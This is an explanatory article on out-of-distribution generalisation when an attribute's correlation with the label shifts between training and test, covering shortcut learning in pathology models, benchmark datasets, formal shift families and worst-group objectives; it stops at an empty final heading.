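# Out-of-distribution generalisation when the correlation between an attribute and the label changes

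## What goes wrong when an attribute predicts the label only in training?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input (a photograph, a scan, a sentence) to one of a fixed set of categories. The correct category is called the label. An attribute is another property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data, such as the background of a photograph or the scanner that produced an X-ray image. A classifier that relies on the attribute does well while the correlation lasts, but starts to make mistakes if it weakens, disappears or reverses, even though the things the classifier has to recognise look the same as before.

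In cancer pathology, several research groups have trained neural networks to predict biomarkers from digital microscope images of thin, stained slices of tumour. These biomarkers are facts about a tumour's genes that otherwise require a laboratory test. In March 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick and elsewhere published a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that examined whether such networks had learned a biomarker's own effect on the tissue or something that merely accompanied it. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

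One of the biomarkers was a mutation in BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. Here BRAF status is the label and MSI is the attribute. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the networks predicted BRAF status from the combination and did not isolate the BRAF signal. To separate the two signals, the researchers measured accuracy within subgroups of patients, such as those with MSI-positive tumours or those with high-grade breast cancers. The attribute is the same for everyone in such a subgroup, so it cannot help the networks tell patients apart.

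The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* says that accuracy "fell substantially" in these subgroups, but doesn't say by how much. On certain tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, a rating that pathologists already assign, gave around 75%.

The subgroup test is good evidence that part of the reported accuracy came from the attribute. It is weaker evidence that the networks would fail at another hospital, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together for biological reasons and may well do so there too. The researchers worry about patients who have one without the other, because the two point to different treatments and a system that confuses them would misdirect those patients' care.

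Other cases involve attributes that clearly change from place to place. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount a 2018 study of pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicated how common pneumonia was at that hospital. The NeurIPS tutorial *Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes a similar case with COVID-19, in which networks classified radiographs by the height of the patient's shoulders, which reflected how staff took scans early in the pandemic.

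### Distributions, risk and ordinary training

A distribution, for present purposes, fixes how probable each combination of input and label is. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. The training examples come from a training distribution $P_{tr}(X,Y)$, and the cases that the classifier meets in use come from a test distribution $P_{te}(X,Y)$. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. The simplest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a predictor $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss:

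$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

With the simplest loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since nobody has the whole distribution to hand. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ available examples instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021), a survey of the field, attributes ERM's success to the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a predictor that does well on a large enough training set should also do well at test. The survey defines the out-of-distribution problem as the case in which the test distribution $P_{te}$ differs from the training distribution $P_{tr}$ and is unknown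 during training.

Distributions can differ in many ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. The pneumonia scans fit neither description well. They are an example of correlation shift, in which the joint distribution of attribute and label (how often each combination occurs) changes while the distribution of inputs given both stays the same.

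### An example with two clues

A small example shows how ERM goes wrong. The task is to sort images into class 0 and class 1, and each class makes up half of the images in both training and test. Each image has a shape and a colour, which are independent given the label. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and test. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. Colour is the attribute, and shape is the core feature, meaning a part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across the distributions considered.

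If both clues indicate the same class, the choice is easy. The interesting images are those where the clues disagree. Take one whose shape indicates class 1 and whose colour indicates class 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by how often it produces that pair of clues. In training this gives:

- class 1: 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.0375
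- class 0: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.1125

The odds are 3 to 1 for class 0, the class that the colour indicates. Swapping the classes gives the same odds, again in favour of the class that the colour indicates. So the predictor with the lowest possible training risk predicts that class for every image. Shape affects only how confident the predictor should be, with odds of 27 to 1 when shape and colour agree and 3 to 1 when they disagree.

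Four things can happen with an image, and their frequencies follow from multiplying the two rates.

| Shape | Colour | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| wrong | right | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A predictor that follows colour is right in the first and third rows, which add up to 90% in training and 10% at test. A predictor that follows shape is right in the first two rows, which add up to 75% in both. Someone who compared them on held-out images from the training distribution would pick the colour predictor, and could not tell from those scores that it does far worse than guessing once the colours reverse.

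More training data would only make ERM more certain to learn the colour rule, because that rule is optimal for the training distribution. This distinguishes the problem from overfitting, where a predictor fits accidents of a small sample. ERM relies on colour here only because colour agrees with the label more often than shape does. If colour had agreed in 70% of training images, the odds would have been 9 to 7 that shape was right when the two disagreed, and ERM would have followed shape instead.

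In this example, the distribution of colours within each class changes between training and test, while each class remains half of the data, so this is not label shift. It is not covariate shift either, because the probability of the label given the input also changes. An image whose shape indicates class 1 and whose colour indicates class 0 belongs to class 1 with probability 1/4 in training and 27/28 at test.

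Accuracy on the training distribution hides the problem because it is an average. A group is the set of data points with the same label and attribute value, and this example has four groups. In training, the two groups where colour agrees with the label each contain 45% of the images, and the two where it disagrees each contain 5%. The colour rule classifies every image correctly in the large groups and incorrectly in the small ones. Its worst-group risk, which is its highest risk in any group, is therefore 1. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in all four groups.

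### Three datasets built on the same pattern

Most experiments on the problem use a handful of datasets, and three recur constantly.

Colored MNIST is close to an image version of the two-clue example. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The training data come from two environments, which are sources of data with their own distributions, such as two hospitals. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first environment, 90% in the second, and 10% at test. Colour is therefore a stronger clue than shape in both training environments, and in their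 experiments a network trained by ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate at test.

In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is a water or land background instead of a colour. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed photographs of birds from one collection on backgrounds from another. Waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. In that paper, ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in the worst group. The high average is misleading because it weights each group by its share of the skewed training data, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and data.

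CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, already contained such a correlation. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the attribute. According to Bell and Wang, women make up 95% of the blond-haired faces. Blond men form the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%). ERM scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes with two groups per class, a setting that *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises as very simplistic. Hospital data can have many classes and many attributes, including attributes that nobody has thought to record.

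### What "spurious" means

An association like the one between colour and label is commonly called a spurious correlation. The word "spurious" causes some confusion because people may use it to object to quite different things.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that the two quantities go together by chance or because a third quantity drives both. Few machine-learning researchers reason this way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and recorded the objections raised to the correlations studied. Researchers cited causation in only 12 papers (4%). The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to unseen data. Researchers called the correlation irrelevant to the task in 104 papers, harmful in 80, and unlike anything a human would use in 53. A paper could be counted under more than one objection.

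These complaints often apply together. Grass does not make an animal a cow, it has no bearing on what the word "cow" means, and a photographer can find cows on a beach. But a correlation can be stable without being causal, as in Bell and Wang's example of tides. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the phase of the moon. A floodlit harbour has the same tides as a dark one, so the brightness does not cause the tides, but someone who predicted the tides from the moonlight might still do fairly well from year to year.

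In content moderation, relying on an attribute can cause errors even if its correlation with the label is the same in training and test. Minorities receive a disproportionate share of online abuse, so comments that mention them are consistently more likely to be toxic. A filter that uses this correlation will also penalise innocent comments, and Bell and Wang cite systems that rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The filter is supposed to detect toxicity, and mentioning a group is not itself toxic. BRAF and MSI look more like this case than like the metal token.

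In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that have no effect on the label from features that affect the label but don't determine it alone. The word "not" in a film review is an example of the second kind, because it often affects whether the review is favourable but isn't enough to determine this by itself. They argue that the second kind is more common in language tasks, so a system that learned to ignore such features would lose information it needs. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word wouldn't change the label, and that changing a word can change the label even when the two are uncorrelated. He concludes that someone with domain knowledge has to decide which correlations are a real threat.

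The formal problem uses instability as the criterion for a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, and *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a later survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), likewise explains the name by the tendency of such correlations to change when the distribution shifts. This criterion is practical because anyone with labelled data from two distributions can look for instability. Establishing causation generally requires an intervention, which a fixed set of images does not allow, and relevance depends on what the classifier is for. In the two-clue example, colour is unstable because its correlation with the label differs between training and test, and the argument does not depend on why colour went with the label in the first place.

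Instability is also hard to use as a criterion for spuriousness because, as Bell and Wang observe, researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify to which distributions. Someone can describe a distribution in which any given correlation fails, including the one between shape and label, so a demand to generalise everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Colour counts as unstable in the example only because it agrees with the label 10% of the time in the test distribution. If it agreed 90% of the time wherever anyone used the classifier, the colour rule would be the better predictor.

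## What is allowed to change between training and test?

A general statement of the problem has to specify the shift family, which is the set of test distributions the classifier might face. If this set contained every possible distribution, the training data would be no guide to the test data, whereas ERM would be enough if the set contained only the training distribution. The definitions in use lie between these extremes, holding some parts of the training distribution fixed and letting others vary.

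### A family in which one factor varies

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define a family whose members differ only in how the attribute goes with the label. Write $y$ for the label, $a$ for the attribute and $x$ for the input, and let $D$ index the members of the family. Each member has the form

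$$p_D(y,a,x)=p(y)\,p_D(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid a,y)$$

Any joint distribution of three quantities splits into three factors like these. The assumption is that only the middle factor, which has the subscript $D$, may differ between training and test.

The factor $p(y)$ is how common each label is. Holding it fixed rules out label shift, such as a test hospital where pneumonia is twice as common as in the training data.

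The factor $p_D(a\mid y)$ is how common each attribute value is within a class. In the two-clue example it is determined by the rate $q$ at which colour agrees with the label, which is 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test. Puli and colleagues require this factor to be positive for every attribute value in the family and every label that can occur, so $q$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Since the training distribution belongs to the family, every combination of label and attribute that can occur at test has positive probability in training, a condition called overlap.

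The factor $p(x\mid a,y)$ is the distribution of inputs within a group. If it is fixed, the test set can't include scans from a new model of scanner, or cows of a breed absent from the training photographs. In the example, shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time, whatever the colour. The test images come from the same four groups as the training images, but in different proportions.

None of this guarantees that the input contains a separate core feature. Puli and colleagues give a numerical example. The label is a random number $y$, and the attribute $a$ is $cy$ plus noise, where $c$ is 1 in training and −1 at test. The input consists of two measurements, $x_1=y-a$ and $x_2=y+a$, each with its own noise. The covariance of $x_1$ with the label is $1-c$, and that of $x_2$ is $1+c$, so only $x_2$ is correlated with the label in training and only $x_1$ at test. The best predictor for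 the training distribution does worse at test than a predictor that ignores the input. The attribute cancels in the sum $x_1+x_2$, so the sum has the same relation to the label for every $c$, but computing it requires both measurements.

### What happens to the probability of the label given the input

The classifier receives only $x$, so what matters to it is $p_D(y\mid x)$. Summing the factorisation over the attribute and applying Bayes' rule gives

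$$p_D(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\sum_a p_D(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid a,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\sum_a p_D(a\mid y')\,p(x\mid a,y')}$$

The varying factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and in general it doesn't cancel. This is easiest to see when the attribute is visible in the input, as colour is. Each sum then has only one non-zero term, and the odds of class 1 against class 0 are

$$\frac{p_D(1\mid x)}{p_D(0\mid x)}=\frac{p(1)}{p(0)}\times\frac{p_D(a\mid 1)}{p_D(a\mid 0)}\times\frac{p(x\mid a,1)}{p(x\mid a,0)}$$

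In the earlier example, the image's shape indicates class 1 and its colour indicates class 0. The first ratio is 1 because the classes are equally common. The second is $(1-q)/q$, which is 1/9 in training and 9 at test. The third is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The odds for class 1 are therefore 1 to 3 in training and 27 to 1 at test, as before.

The formula also gives the best rule for every other value of $q$. The best rule follows colour when $q$ is above 0.75 and shape when $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below 0.25, it predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates. This reversed rule is right 90% of the time at $q=0.1$, but someone who trained at $q=0.9$ would have no reason to choose it.

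Like the example, then, the general problem is not covariate shift. Nor is it label shift, because the distribution of inputs within a class, $\sum_a p_D(a\mid y)\,p(x\mid a,y)$, contains the varying factor too. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, point out that label shift does hold if one treats the pair of label and attribute as a single, larger label. A probability learned in training can then be converted to the test distribution:

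$$p_{te}(y,a\mid x)\propto p_{tr}(y,a\mid x)\,\frac{p_{te}(y,a)}{p_{tr}(y,a)}$$

For the image above, the group with label 1 grows from 5% of the data to 45%, and the group with label 0 shrinks from 45% to 5%. Each change multiplies the odds of label 1 by 9, so the training odds of 1 to 3 become 27 to 1 at test. The conversion requires the group frequencies at test, which Sun and colleagues estimate from unlabelled test inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the test distribution during training can't use the conversion until those inputs arrive.

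In two special cases, $p(y\mid x)$ does not change. In the trivial case, the attribute does not affect the input once the label is given, so $p(x\mid a,y)$ equals $p(x\mid y)$ and the varying factor $p_D(a\mid y)$ sums to one over $a$. In the more important case, each input can occur with only one label. The odds between labels given the input are then zero or infinite in every member of the family, and no change in $p_D(a\mid y)$ can alter them. Only the frequencies of the inputs change, which makes the problem a kind of covariate shift.

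The two-clue example would become such a case if shape always agreed with the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM would find the shape rule, because the colour rule still gets 10% of the training images wrong. If a network relies on the attribute anyway, the cause must be the finite sample or the way the network learns. Photographs of birds are probably close to this case, since an expert can usually name the bird on any background.

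### Wider and narrower families

Several other definitions keep $p(x\mid a,y)$ fixed but differ in what else can change. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define correlation shift as a shift that leaves both $p(y)$ and $p(x\mid a,y)$ the same in training and test. This is the family of Puli and colleagues without the requirement that probabilities be positive, although Yi and colleagues separately assume that the training set contains every group. They exclude changes in $p(y)$ because those would cause errors unrelated to the attribute.

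Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, study clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Here the label is the condition and the attribute is the caregiver. The family contains every distribution that could result from reassigning patients to caregivers according to their condition, including assignments in which some caregiver never sees some condition. Feder and colleagues also assume that part of the note is unaffected by the caregiver's style, and that some function of the note recovers this part exactly. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) similarly describes a family whose members share the relation between the label and the meaningful part of the input. Such an assumption restores the core feature, which the factorisation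 alone doesn't guarantee.

The widest of these families also lets the label frequencies change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g\alpha_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and labels within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share. The test distribution is $\sum_g\beta_g P_g$, where the shares $\beta_g$ can be anything. In the two-clue example, this leaves three free numbers, since the four shares must add up to one. With the label frequencies fixed, there are only two, one for each class.

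| Definition | Label frequencies | Attribute within each class | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues | fixed | free, always positive | none |
| Yi and colleagues | fixed | free | every group occurs in training |
| Feder and colleagues | fixed | free, may be zero | style-free part recoverable from the input |
| Sun and colleagues | free | free | unlabelled test inputs, to adapt the predictor |
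| Yang and colleagues | free | free | none |

The choice affects which predictors appear vulnerable to the shift. If the classes stay equally common, a program that answers "class 1" to every image has an error rate of 50% on every test distribution in the family. If the group shares are free to change, the test set may consist entirely of class 0, and the program gets every image wrong. With free shares, the worst test distribution for any predictor contains only the group it does worst on, which is why worst-group risk and this family so often appear together.

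Yang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for any change in group shares, and divide it into four basic kinds. They start by splitting the input into core features $x_{core}$ and attributes $a$, which gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x_{core}\mid y)}{p(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{p(a\mid y,x_{core})}{p(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot p(y)$$

They assume that the first term is stable, so trouble must come from the other two.

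- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes with the label in training and is independent of it at test.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, but not at test.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training, but not at test.
- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values never occur in training but do occur at test.

Only spurious correlation and attribute imbalance fit the family of Puli and colleagues, because class imbalance changes $p(y)$ and attribute generalisation violates overlap. Attribute imbalance poses a different difficulty from spurious correlation. If the attribute is independent of the label, the middle term equals one however rare some attribute values are, so the ideal prediction does not change. The risk is that a learner has too few examples of the rare values to learn that prediction.

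Real datasets mix these kinds of shift. Of the twelve that Yang and colleagues examined, four show spurious correlation, and only one of those, the cat and dog photographs in MetaShift, shows no other kind. Waterbirds also has attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Their 2023 experiments, which trained more than 10,000 models, suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Training the final layer of a network on rebalanced data raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 points under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where test attributes were new.

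### How the attribute comes to go with the label

Whether $p(x\mid a,y)$ stays fixed depends on how the data arise, which the factorisation doesn't specify. A causal graph represents this with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The direction of the arrow between input and label matters here, and so does what links the attribute to the label.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with reviews. In the first example, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. The attribute is the film's genre, which also shapes the text. In the second example, the program predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the input causes the label. The attribute is the sentiment of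 the text.

An attribute and a label can be correlated because they share a cause. For example, if book buyers write more positive reviews than clothes buyers and are also quicker to mark reviews as helpful, product type creates a correlation between sentiment and helpfulness votes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) treats a similar case, "provenance shift", in which the source of a record influences both its contents and its outcome, and the correlation between source and outcome changes at test.

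Selection can also create a correlation between the attribute and the label. Suppose the training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the training set even if it isn't among films in general. The attribute can also be a direct effect of the label, as in Colored MNIST, where Arjovsky and colleagues chose each image's colour according to its label.

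When label and attribute together produce the input, $p(x\mid a,y)$ describes that process, and it's reasonable to expect it to stay fixed when a common cause becomes more or less frequent. Selection that depends only on label and attribute also leaves it fixed, whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In the helpfulness example with a common cause, however, $p(x\mid a,y)$ can change. If the share of generous book buyers grows, more thin reviews will collect helpful votes, so the texts of positive, helpful reviews will change on average. This changes $p(x\mid a,y)$ as well as the association between sentiment and votes, so the new distribution is outside the family. Veitch and colleagues need an extra assumption for this case, that the common cause adds to the effect of the text without interacting with it. Otherwise the relation between text and votes could differ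 everywhere, and nothing learned about it in training would apply at test.

### No single independence condition fits every graph

Many training methods try to make a network ignore the attribute by imposing an independence condition. Some require the network's output to be independent of the attribute across the whole dataset, and others only among examples with the same label. A method that imposes a condition the core features don't satisfy would penalise a network for using them, so Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) asked which condition the core features satisfy in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

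In their graph, hidden core features cause the label, and the core features and the attribute together produce the input. If the label also causes the attribute, the core features help predict the label and therefore the attribute, so the core features and the attribute are dependent across the whole dataset. They are independent among examples with the same label, so the independence condition has to be imposed within each label. The same is true if the label and the attribute are correlated because of how the examples were selected.

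With a common cause, by contrast, the core features and the attribute are independent in the dataset as a whole but dependent among examples with the same label. For example, a poorly written review with many helpful votes probably had generous readers, and generous readers are associated with positive sentiment. So among reviews with many helpful votes, bad writing predicts positive sentiment.

In the two-clue example, the shape rule predicts class 1 for 70% of the training images whose colour indicates class 1, and for 30% of the rest. A method that required these rates to be equal would reject the shape rule, even though it is the rule we want. Within each class, the shape rule's predictions don't depend on colour, so a method that required equal rates only within each class would accept it.

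Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for all the graphs they consider. For any method built on one fixed condition, there is a graph and a training set for which its predictor's risk will vary with the strength of the association, even with only one attribute. Yi and colleagues prove that a predictor that is independent of the attribute within each label has the same risk throughout their family. The two results are consistent because Yi and colleagues assume that $p(x\mid a,y)$ is fixed, which is generally false when the input causes the label and a common cause links label and attribute.

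In practice, it is hard to find out which graph applies. Anyone can check whether the attribute and label are correlated in the data, but Kaur and colleagues show that the mechanism can be identified from the data only under special conditions. Otherwise, someone who knows how the data were generated has to specify it.

They tested the effect of a wrong choice on small NORB, a dataset of toy photographs, in a version where the label determined the lighting. Accuracy on the test domain was 72.7% when they imposed independence across the whole dataset, 79.7% when they imposed it within each label, and 85.4% when they imposed it within each combination of label and training domain. ERM reached 65.5%. The comparison between conditions is fair because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the absolute figures overstate how well the method would do in practice, because the researchers tuned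 all methods on validation data that followed the test distribution, which a real user wouldn't have.

### Measuring the two kinds of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2021), proposed a way to measure how much of each kind of shift a dataset contains. They distinguish correlation shift from diversity shift, in which the test data have features that never occur in training, such as sketches when all the training images are photographs. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ range over the values of features that do not determine the label. The set $S$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

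$$D_{div}=\frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{cor}=\frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. In the two-clue example, both colours occur in training and test, so diversity shift is 0. Each colour makes up half of the images in both, and for each colour the probability of each class changes by 0.8. These changes sum to 1.6 over the two classes, which gives a correlation shift of 0.8.

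In practice nobody knows $p$ and $q$. Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell which distribution each labelled example came from, then estimated the two densities from the features it had learned.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
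| DomainNet | style of image | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | colour of digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | setting of animals and vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected test photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most datasets have a lot of one kind of shift and almost none of the other, partly because of how people built them. Ye and colleagues selected the images for CelebA and NICO to imitate Colored MNIST. Their first CelebA training environment has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, and their test environment has 362 of each. ImageNet-V2 is more surprising, because its shift is hard to see by eye.

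The estimates are rough. When the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled, the formula gives about 0.75, well above the estimate of 0.55. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, *OoD-Bench* reports a diversity shift of 1.07 ± 0.80, although the quantity cannot exceed 1. The definition also assumes that a fixed rule assigns the label to each input, which is the special case in which $p(y\mid x)$ does not change. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because a quarter of its labels are flipped at random.

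The division is still useful for comparing methods. Ye and colleagues ran ERM and fifteen alternatives on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No alternative ranked above ERM in both groups. This fits the result of Kaur and colleagues, and a good score on sketches is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle reversed colours.

Researchers still use the taxonomy, but they don't always define its terms the same way. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable behind both features and labels. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025), which studies graph-structured data, defines correlation shift as a shift in which the distribution of inputs stays the same. The two-clue example would not be a correlation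 shift under this definition, because images whose two clues agree make up 70% of the training data and 30% of the test data.

### When real data fall outside the family

Label frequencies are rarely the same in two places. This violation is the easiest to deal with if the test frequencies are known, because one can reweight the examples to match them, as Ye and colleagues suggest.

Groups missing from the training data are harder to handle. If the data include no images from a hospital's scanner, for example, reweighting can't produce them. NICO++, one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, has 60 classes and six attributes, and at least one of its groups has no training examples.

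The most awkward violations concern $p(x\mid a,y)$, because they can occur even when every recorded attribute value appears in training. Suppose that the recorded attribute is "water background", but that some backgrounds are lakes and others are open sea. Write $b$ for this finer distinction. If the input depends on the background only through $b$, then

$$p(x\mid a,y)=\sum_b p(b\mid a,y)\,p(x\mid b,y)$$

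If the test photographs contain more sea, $p(b\mid a,y)$ changes, and so does the factor that was supposed to stay fixed. The same happens if a hospital replaces its metal tokens with ones of another shape. Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help when the inputs change in ways that the label and attribute do not capture.

The core features can change too. In small NORB, each domain contains different toys, so the relation between category and appearance differs slightly between domains. This is why Kaur and colleagues gained almost six points there by imposing independence within each domain as well as each label. The same refinement gained only 0.7 points on Colored MNIST, where the digits come from the same distribution in every domain.

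They also made a version of Waterbirds in which weather effects appear in half of the training images and all of the test images. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 66.0% to 37.0%, and all sixteen methods they compared got worse. Their own method used information about both the weather and the background, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.5%.

Counting the weather as part of the attribute can restore the assumption that $p(x\mid a,y)$ is fixed, but it makes overlap harder to satisfy, because every combination of bird, background and weather must then occur in training. With two classes and ten binary attributes, there are 2,048 groups that need training examples.

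## Which predictor counts as the best one?

A shift family specifies which test distributions are possible, but a predictor usually does well on some of them and badly on others. To rank predictors, we also need an objective, a rule that combines a predictor's risks on these distributions into one number to minimise. People who agree on the family can still disagree on the best predictor if they use different objectives.

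### Four objectives

The simplest objective is the risk on one specified test distribution, $R_{P_{te}}(f)$. Using it requires knowing that distribution, which is rarely possible during training.

A more cautious objective is the worst-case risk over the shift family $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{F}} R_P(f)$$

The symbol sup means the highest risk across the family, or the limit that the risks approach if none is highest. This objective doesn't require assumptions about which distributions are likely, but an improbable distribution can determine which predictor is chosen.

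A third option is to minimise worst-group risk. If $R_{y,a}(f)$ is the risk in the group with label $y$ and attribute $a$, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \max_{y,a} R_{y,a}(f)$$

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise between the average and the worst case. They treat environments as random draws from a distribution $\mathbb{Q}$, so a predictor's risk $R^e(f)$ in environment $e$ is random too. They then minimise a quantile of it:

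$$\min_f\ \inf\{t:\Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}(R^e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the best predictor is the one with the lowest 90th-percentile risk across environments. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ gives the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero.

### When worst-case risk equals worst-group risk

If the distribution of inputs within each group is fixed, a predictor's risk in each group is fixed too. Only the group shares differ between members of the family. Write $\beta_{y,a}$ for these shares, which add up to one. The overall risk is linear in them:

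$$R_\beta(f)=\sum_{y,a}\beta_{y,a}\,R_{y,a}(f)$$

This is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the shares can take any values, a test distribution made up entirely of the worst group reaches that limit:

$$\max_\beta R_\beta(f)=\max_{y,a}R_{y,a}(f)$$

For this family, then, worst-case risk and worst-group risk are the same objective.

If the label frequencies $p(y)$ are fixed, each share is $p(y)\,p_D(a\mid y)$, and the risk becomes

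$$R_D(f)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_a p_D(a\mid y)\,R_{y,a}(f)$$

The inner sum is a weighted average within one class. It is largest when all the examples in that class have the attribute value on which the predictor does worst. If the attribute frequencies within each class are otherwise free, this gives

$$\sup_D R_D(f)=\sum_y p(y)\,\max_a R_{y,a}(f)$$

In Puli and colleagues' family, where every attribute value must keep some positive probability, the risk can get arbitrarily close to this limit but cannot reach it.

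The new expression averages the classes' worst risks, so it is smaller than worst-group risk unless those risks are equal. In the two-clue example, one possible rule predicts class 1 unless both clues indicate class 0. In class 1, its error rate is 0% when colour is right and 25% when colour is wrong. In class 0, the rates are 25% and 100%. Its worst-group risk is therefore 1, but with equally common classes its worst-case risk is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625.

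The choice of objective can change which predictor is best. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, and that a network which looks only at the lungs has an error rate of 25% in every group. A program that declares every patient healthy has an error rate of 10% on any test set with the same share of pneumonia cases, so it beats the network if $p(y)$ is fixed. But it misses every case of pneumonia, so its worst-group risk is 1, compared with 0.25 for the network. A hospital would presumably prefer the network.

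### Shape or colour?

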